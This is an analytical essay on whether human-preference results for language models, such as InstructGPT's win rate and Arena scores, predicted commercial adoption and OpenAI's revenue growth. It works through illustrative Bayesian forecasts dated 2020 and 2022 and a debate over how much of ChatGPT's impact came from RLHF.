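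The most direct attempt is a student thesis, Lisk's *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (2026), which matched 53 models' Arena scores with 27 weeks of traffic. Lisk used the scores to control for quality while estimating how customers respond to prices, and his main results don't include the effect of the score itself. That effect would be hard to detect in his data. The scores ran from 1211 to 1486 with a median of 1411, so the top model would beat the median one only 61% of the time, while prices varied 1,800-fold. The sample also included only models that had reached the weekly top 30 at least once, which hides any difference in ratings that kept other models unpopular.

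Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, looked at prices, traffic and performance, including Arena data. Closed models, which only their owners can license, accounted for 80% of OpenRouter's tokens. They cost about six times as much as open models but led by only about 10% on key benchmarks. Many customers chose a closed model when an open one was cheaper and better on the measures available.

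By a rough calculation, votes fall far short of explaining this. If the 80% were a win rate in a head-to-head contest, it would require a lead of about 240 Arena points, nearly the whole gap between the worst and best models in Lisk's sample. The calculation also ignores the price difference, which should have pushed customers the other way. Market shares aren't win rates, and each side offered many models, but the comparison suggests that something besides preferred answers was keeping customers. Nagle and Yue proposed switching costs, trust in a brand and lack of information, but could not separate their effects.

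Lisk found a similar barrier between open and closed models. When one product's price changed, demand shifted about fifteen times more strongly towards products on the same side than towards those on the other. The exact ratio depends on his assumption about total market size.

Price alone doesn't predict use well either. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about 9,000 times the usage of Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, at 38 times the price. Customers were clearly paying for some kind of quality, but they weren't simply buying the most powerful model, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 Pro, at about $35 per million tokens, saw little use.

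Benchmark scores have the same limitation. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that in early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost more than twice as much and scored 60.4% against 72.9% on a programming test. The comparison was not entirely fair to Gemini, which had just been released and had usage limits. Fradkin also found that better models gain users within weeks, but not always at a rival's expense. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly took traffic from its own predecessor, while Gemini 2.0 Flash grew without any visible loss to the models he compared it with. A company whose new model mainly replaces its old one could see little new revenue, even if users much prefer the new model.

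Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, added data from Microsoft's cloud service and found that no single model was the favourite for every use. An overall rating averages over these uses, so it can be accurate without identifying the best model for a particular customer. Most firms also used mainly one model, even as more of them tried several.

Voters reward some things that a business may not want to pay for. Caoui analysed about 85,000 Arena votes and estimated what made an answer more likely to win. Models with higher benchmark scores did better, but including a table in an answer was worth as much, on average, as six to ten extra points on a 100-point index of benchmark results, depending on the statistical model. Voters also liked a positive tone. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) studied a French government-backed arena with about 137,000 decisive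 votes and found that bold text and a varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning. Formatting can still be valuable, since a table can make an answer much easier to use, but bold text is no use to software that reads a model's output automatically.

Caoui explained why votes and purchases can differ even when voters are sincere. Arena visitors see no prices, lose nothing by switching and don't care whether a model is built into their email. They are also unusually interested in the technology. Voters on English prompts declared both answers bad 19% of the time in mid-2024 and 11% a year later. People may also become harder to please, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues from repeated Arena votes on models, many of which hadn't changed. If so, an output that wins today may be too poor to sell in a year.

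OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, according to Nagle and Yue, and its traffic leans towards programming and role-play. These data don't include ChatGPT's subscribers. The studies support only the conclusion that a modest lead in preference is a poor guide to market share when most popular models are fairly good. They can't show how customers respond to a gap as wide as InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3. That win rate corresponds to about 300 Arena points, which is more than the full range in Lisk's sample.

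### The tally

The count depends almost entirely on the definition of success:

| Group | Cases | The tested model became a lasting commercial product | Companies later used a related method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that matched larger ones | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Models with good ratings or rating-based training | 5 | 0 | 5 |

LaMDA came closest to meeting the stricter definition of success because it was briefly used in Bard. Under the looser definition, only PET fails, though RETRO is debatable. The entire second group passes because training on human ratings became common, which is hardly evidence that these five experiments predicted anything.

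InstructGPT only just meets the stricter definition, because OpenAI used a different method from the paper's to train the models it put on its API in January 2022. A more useful definition would clearly include InstructGPT and still exclude BlenderBot 3. For instance, it could require that the company sold a model trained in much the same way and earned a stated amount from it within three years. For most of the ten cases, nobody has published the figures needed to apply that test.

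Ten cases are also too few to justify any particular hit rate. None of the five models that matched larger ones succeeded, but even if those five were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. They aren't a random sample, so the data don't support even that limit. The ten cases do show that neither a favourable size ratio nor a good rating is enough by itself.

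Timing also limits which cases a forecaster could have used. When InstructGPT appeared in January 2022, the results for PET, T0, FLAN and RETRO were public, but the last three were only weeks or months old, too recent to count as failures. LaMDA's paper had been out for about a week. The GPT-4o and Llama 4 episodes came more than three years later.

A good preference result was probably stronger evidence of future commercial success in 2022 than it is now, because fewer companies had one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of successful chatbots have such a result. If only 30% of unsuccessful ones do, the result raises a forecast of success from 20% to 44%. If 80% of unsuccessful ones do, it raises the forecast from 20% to only 23%.

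## Writing the forecast as of 2020, early 2022 and late 2022

Base rates and warnings only help a forecaster who commits to a number on a particular day. The wording of the questions comes first, because almost any later event can seem to confirm a vague one. At each information date, the three forecasts can read as follows:

- Outputs: two years later, people judging a broad mix of requests prefer the human-feedback version of OpenAI's largest language model to its base model at least 60% of the time.
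- Switching: within two years, at least half of the text traffic on OpenAI's API goes to models with human-feedback training, while base models remain on sale.
- Revenue: two years later, OpenAI's monthly revenue is at least ten times as high.

All the probabilities below are illustrative, and nobody wrote them down at the time. Suppose an OpenAI employee in March 2022 gives the revenue forecast a prior of 10%, meaning the probability before any evidence about human feedback. That is odds of 1:9. The employee then judges that the evidence is three times as likely to appear if the growth is coming as if it isn't. This factor is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

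1:9 × 3 = 3:9 = 1:3, or a probability of 1/(1 + 3) = 25%

A ratio of 1.5 would have given 14%, and a ratio of 6 would have given 40%. Hardly anyone could justify choosing 3 over either of those, so an honest forecast includes the range from 14% to 40%.

Evidence with a common cause should count only once. Labelers preferred InstructGPT, OpenAI said customers preferred it, and its share of traffic rose, but all three may mostly reflect the same improvement in ease of use. A forecaster who treated them as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 27 and raise a 10% probability to 75%.

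### 30 September 2020

An outsider could use the summarization paper, the 2019 experiment in which labelers rewarded copying, and OpenAI's announcements about its new API, including the plan to let developers tune models with human feedback. Schick and Schütze's small model, which beat GPT-3 on language tests, was also public.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano recalled that his team had polished the summarization result until it "seemed to be production-ready", and that some of its members then started applying it to products. He published this in 2023, too late for an outsider to use in any of these forecasts, though an insider could have known it in 2020.

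| Forecast | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Answer | With half the ratio | With twice the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 50% | 3 | 75% | 60% | 86% |
| Switching | 20% | 1.5 | 27% | 16% | 43% |
| Revenue | 60% | 1.1 | 62% | 45% | 77% |

The ratio of 3 for outputs comes from two guesses. If human feedback was going to work in the largest models on broad tasks, the chance of an early success with summaries was perhaps 90%. If it was going to fail there, the chance was still perhaps 30%, because people can judge a short summary unusually quickly.

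Switching gets a ratio of only 1.5 because customers couldn't switch to a model that OpenAI had not yet put on sale. A good result made a launch somewhat more likely but was only weak evidence of how customers would respond. Halving the ratio gives 0.75, which counts as evidence against switching. That is more pessimistic than the paper warranted, so the lower figures in the last two rows deserve little weight.

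The prior for revenue is high because OpenAI's sales were presumably tiny, not because of human feedback. OpenAI had launched its first commercial product only that June, so even a tenfold increase would leave sales small. Its reported revenue of $28 million for 2022 averages $2.3 million a month, so the forecast came true unless the API was already earning more than about $230,000 a month in September 2020. A forecaster interested in a very large business should have asked about a dollar amount instead. With a threshold of $100 million a year, the answer two years later would have been no.

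The forecast about outputs came true in January 2022, when OpenAI reported that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 by a wide margin. The forecast about switching barely came true, because the reported share of traffic was "about half".

### 31 March 2022, from outside and inside OpenAI

By the end of March 2022 an outsider had the InstructGPT paper, the footnote about the API's different training method and the traffic share. At least one outsider had already made a public forecast. In January, Connor Leahy, a cofounder of the open research group EleutherAI, told VentureBeat that it "seems likely that RLHF will become a standard method for many tasks". He was right, and he said it ten months before ChatGPT was released. But his forecast had no deadline and was about use rather than revenue. He also called InstructGPT one of the first applications of RLHF to a consumer-facing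 product, although OpenAI had used a different method to train the models it offered through its API.

An insider could add OpenAI's revenue, which stayed secret until the following January, and a full record of which customers had access to the new models and how much they used them. Some insiders also knew about the GPT-3.5 base model, which had just finished training, and the chatbot a team had begun to build.

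Since about half of the traffic had already moved, the switching question needs a higher threshold at this date, and the table uses three-quarters.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Answer | With half the ratio | With twice the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Outsider | 75% | 5 | 94% | 88% | 97% |
| Outputs | Insider | 75% | 6 | 95% | 90% | 97% |
| Switching | Outsider | 40% | 3 | 67% | 50% | 80% |
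| Switching | Insider | 40% | 6 | 80% | 67% | 89% |
| Revenue | Outsider | 10% | 1.5 | 14% | 8% | 25% |
| Revenue | Insider | 10% | 3 | 25% | 14% | 40% |

The outputs forecast starts from the September 2020 estimate of 75%. If the gain from human feedback was going to survive in the next generation of models, a clear gain at 175 billion parameters, confirmed by new labelers, was almost certain to appear. If the gain was about to vanish, there might still have been a one-in-five chance of that result, because a large enough base model had already caught up on some tests. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5. It is slightly higher for an insider, who could try the newer models.

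The prior for switching is 40%, because some developers leave a working product alone. Half of the traffic moved while customers still had to choose the new models. That seems about three times as likely if three-quarters of the traffic could be moved (60%) as if it could not (20%). Because InstructGPT had become the default, the forecast would also be more likely to come true, whatever customers thought of the model.

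The insider's ratio of 6 assumes that customers with access had moved nearly all their traffic. If all customers had access and half of the traffic had not moved, the ratio would be closer to 1 and the forecast would be 40%, well below the outsider's. The public figures don't show which of these an insider would have seen.

The probability that revenue grows tenfold in two years starts at 10%, because revenue would have to more than triple each year. An outsider had learned that customers liked the new models, but customers can like a model without spending more, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. An insider also knew that OpenAI had a much stronger base model it had barely begun to sell, which favors growth, and that a heavily used API was bringing in little money, which counts against it. The first fact seems more important for the next two years. If 60% of companies on the way to tenfold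 growth have a much stronger product they have barely begun to sell, compared with 20% of other companies, the ratio is 3.

*OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025), an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $2 billion by the end of 2023. That is about 70 times its revenue for the whole of 2022, so the revenue forecast came true several months before its deadline. An outsider who had given it 14% was not necessarily careless, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The prior is more doubtful, because companies with very low sales multiply them more often than established ones do. A prior of 30% would have led to a forecast of 39% on the same evidence, almost as large an increase as quadrupling the likelihood ratio would have produced.

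The other two forecasts are harder to score. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a later figure for the share of traffic, and it did not put GPT-4's base model on general sale, so customers could not compare it with the finished version.

### 29 November 2022

By the day before ChatGPT's release, an outsider had more evidence to use in a forecast. text-davinci-003 was one day old, and an October paper had described the harm from optimizing too hard against a reward model. DeepMind had described its Sparrow chatbot, and Meta had released BlenderBot 3 to little public enthusiasm. GitHub Copilot had hundreds of thousands of subscribers, and investors had just valued Jasper at $1.5 billion.

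| Forecast | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Answer | With half the ratio | With twice the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 94% | 1.5 | 96% | 92% | 98% |
| Switching | 67% | 1.5 | 75% | 60% | 86% |
| Revenue | 10% | 2 | 18% | 10% | 31% |

The first two rows start from the outsider's answers in March. Neither changes much, because nobody outside OpenAI had had time to test text-davinci-003 properly, and the October paper gave reason to expect the gain to be limited, but not to disappear. OpenAI could have decided to make both of its new large text models follow instructions because customers were switching or because it wanted them to switch, so the ratio for switching is low.

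The revenue forecast starts again from 10% because the two-year period now ends later and begins from a higher level of revenue. Strong sales by companies building on language models seem about twice as likely if OpenAI's own sales were about to multiply (70%) as if they were not (35%). This evidence raises the outsider's forecast to 18%, up from 14% previously. The increase is unrelated to the experiments, because Copilot and Jasper had both started without human-feedback training.

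Employees who knew that ChatGPT was about to come out had a great advantage that day. But the launch was so low-key that many employees outside the project, including some who worked on safety, were unaware of it, according to a report quoted by Willison (2023). An insider asked in October might have doubted that the launch would happen. According to Forbes, also quoted by Willison, OpenAI's leaders revived the shelved chatbot only in November, after image generators such as Stable Diffusion had excited the public. In remarks to CNBC relayed in OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*, Lightcap, the chief operating officer, recalled an entire executive meeting about whether to release it, where people were not sure that it was "something worth our time".

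OpenAI's revenue projections suggest more confidence. *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024* (Dastin, Hu and Dave, 2022) reported on 15 December that OpenAI had recently presented them to investors. The $1 billion projected for 2024 is about 36 times the revenue of 2022. If OpenAI made this pitch before ChatGPT's launch and believed it, insiders considered tenfold growth more likely than not without knowing how popular ChatGPT would be. However, the report doesn't date the pitch, and companies raising money have a reason to be optimistic. In January, Kahn described the same projections as relying on ChatGPT to attract customers.

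Professional investors disagreed about OpenAI's prospects. Dastin and colleagues reported that some large venture-capital firms had declined to invest during 2022, questioning whether OpenAI could justify a higher valuation or compete with Google. Their decisions are limited evidence against revenue growth, because a share sale had valued OpenAI at $20 billion, about 700 times its 2022 revenue. Even an investor who expected revenue to rise tenfold could have refused to pay 70 times the higher figure.

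According to documents described by Fortune, monthly revenue reached $300 million in August 2024, roughly 130 times the average month of 2022.

### How large the effect was, and whether anyone foresaw it

People who followed these events closely still drew opposite conclusions from them. Christiano's post played down RLHF's commercial importance. In the discussion below it, one commenter wrote that they had argued for two years that RLHF was "pushing on commercialization bottlenecks", meaning that it removed obstacles to selling language models. They said this was the main point of disagreement in conversations about whether RLHF research did harm. They estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

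The $10 billion figure was a rough guess that the commenter later supported with some arithmetic. They estimated total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, thought it could vary by about half between years, and attributed half of that variation to how well products did. The variation due to product success would then be $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that.

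Christiano at first found the figure "totally unreasonable". OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, GPT-3, better chips and much else had also affected investment, and he thought that effects of this size would add up to far more than the total variation. Another comment explained why they needn't. For independent causes, the squares of the effects add up, not the effects themselves. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred causes can each shift it by $10 billion, because

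100 × 10² = 100²

and each then accounts for just 1% of the variance. Once Christiano understood how broadly the commenter had defined AI investment, he said he would probably be happy to agree that ChatGPT had raised it by 2% to 5%. The dispute about ChatGPT's size had mostly disappeared. They still disagreed about how much of it came from RLHF.

The commenter started from a weak premise, that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3. This overlooks the newer base model, the dialogue data and the free interface. The commenter later raised their estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after reports that it was the fastest-growing consumer product in history. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, checked that claim and concluded that the growth was exceptional but probably not a record. The figure of 100 million users seemed to come from a single analytics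 company.

Christiano doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised OpenAI's valuation by $10 billion. The valuation rose from the $20 billion reported in December 2022 to about $27 billion after a share sale in April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). That rise is less than $10 billion, and GPT-4 and Microsoft's new investment presumably account for some of it. But the commenter had meant investment in the whole industry, including spending inside Google, which OpenAI's valuation doesn't measure.

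Christiano's stronger argument was that ChatGPT had such an impact because the public had badly underestimated language models, and that people would soon have realized what the models could do anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT only brought $10 billion of investment forward by that long, then at an illustrative return of 10% a year, getting the investment earlier was worth about $300 million. This estimate may understate ChatGPT's role, because many people first tried GPT-4 through ChatGPT, and the public might have learned much less from a release aimed at developers.

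Christiano's argument reduces the credit RLHF deserves for causing the chatbot boom, but it doesn't make the early experiments a worse signal that the boom was coming. If several routes led to popular chatbots, a forecaster should have given such chatbots a higher probability, whichever route the evidence came from.

It is harder to establish whether anyone foresaw the commercial effect. The commenter's two years of arguments would be strong evidence if someone had written them down with dates and probabilities, but the post contains only a recollection made after ChatGPT had succeeded. Leahy's remark has a date and is about adoption. Even experts can misjudge the timing of research. In 2017, Christiano aimed to finish a version of RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018, and he later judged this schedule about 2.5 times too optimistic.

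### If it mattered, why were so few people working on it?

The commenter also remembered Christiano arguing before ChatGPT that RLHF probably didn't remove an important obstacle to selling language models, because otherwise people focused on making models more capable would have been working on it. The commenter warned that this was from memory and might be wrong. Christiano replied that he had never doubted that people would eventually use RLHF and that his team had worked on it "before it was a big deal commercially", but he didn't directly address the recollection.

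The argument is stronger when more people could have noticed the opportunity. If commercial teams would neglect a valuable method 70% of the time, because the market is new, and a worthless one 90% of the time, then neglect has a likelihood ratio of 0.78 and lowers the worked example's 25% forecast only to 21%. In a mature market with dozens of competitors, the chance of everyone neglecting a valuable method might be 10%, and the forecast would fall to 4%.

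The market for language models in 2020 was of the first kind. OpenAI's API was a few months old, and few companies had a model anywhere near GPT-3's size. Even in 2021, when customers were switching to the instruction-following models, only OpenAI could see the traffic, so competitors couldn't observe the opportunity and respond to it. OpenAI's revenue would hardly have impressed them even if they had known it.

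There is little evidence that purely commercial teams had discovered the value of the reinforcement learning step for themselves. The commenter said that Anthropic was the only other lab focused on capabilities that had set up RLHF, and discounted it because many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind's Sparrow, which predates ChatGPT, is a counterexample, but it was not independent of OpenAI's work, because Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on fine-tuning language models with human feedback, had moved to DeepMind. Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. The commenter replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety.

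The wider family of methods was much more popular. By early 2022 Google had tuned FLAN to follow instructions and LaMDA on people's ratings, and an open collaboration had built T0. The market-efficiency argument therefore suggests that making models follow instructions was valuable and that reinforcement learning added little to it, which is close to Christiano's view.

The argument works poorly for the chat interface. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, OpenAI's chief executive recalled that the model for ChatGPT had been on the API for about ten months, and that he had expected somebody else to build such a product. Nobody had comparable success with one, so a forecaster using this argument in the autumn of 2022 would have concluded that a general chatbot had little commercial value. Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI's own rules long barred developers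 from most of the interesting uses of chatbots, and neglect is evidence of low value only when people are free to try.

### Where such a forecast goes wrong

Later knowledge is hard to keep out of a forecast, even for someone who checks dates. If an outsider's list for September 2020 included Christiano's later recollection that the result seemed ready for production, with a likelihood ratio of 2, the switching forecast would rise from 27% to 43%. Hindsight can also affect which method a forecaster asks about. In 2020 there was no obvious reason to ask about human feedback instead of Schick and Schütze's method, so a forecaster should run the same exercise on both and check whether it favours human feedback only because of facts that came later.

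The size ratios are also a poor basis for extrapolation. A human-feedback model beat one 10 times its size in 2020 and one 135 times its size in 2022, but the ratio rose because OpenAI tested a small model against a much larger opponent on different tasks. Extending the trend to a next figure of about 1,800 would ignore those differences. Extrapolating across sizes is difficult even for specialists. Christiano had expected some more ambitious training methods, in which models debate or break problems into parts, to start working with models the size of curie, one of OpenAI's smaller ones. He later estimated that he was off by about two orders of magnitude.

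Treating labelers as buyers can improve a forecaster's score even though the reasoning is wrong. In the outsider's March 2022 forecast about outputs, the InstructGPT comparisons had a likelihood ratio of 5 because labelers were judging outputs. Using the same ratio for revenue would have raised the revenue forecast from 14% to 36%. Revenue did multiply, so the mistake would have improved the score. The same mistake would have worsened the score for BlenderBot 3, which raters preferred to its predecessor but which never became popular.

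A forecaster can just as easily credit one training step, RLHF, with the success of a whole product. In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI planned to release text-davinci-003 and hold back its chatbot. If it had kept to that plan, a forecaster who attributed commercial success entirely to RLHF would still have expected 100 million users within two months, for a model that probably only developers would have tried.
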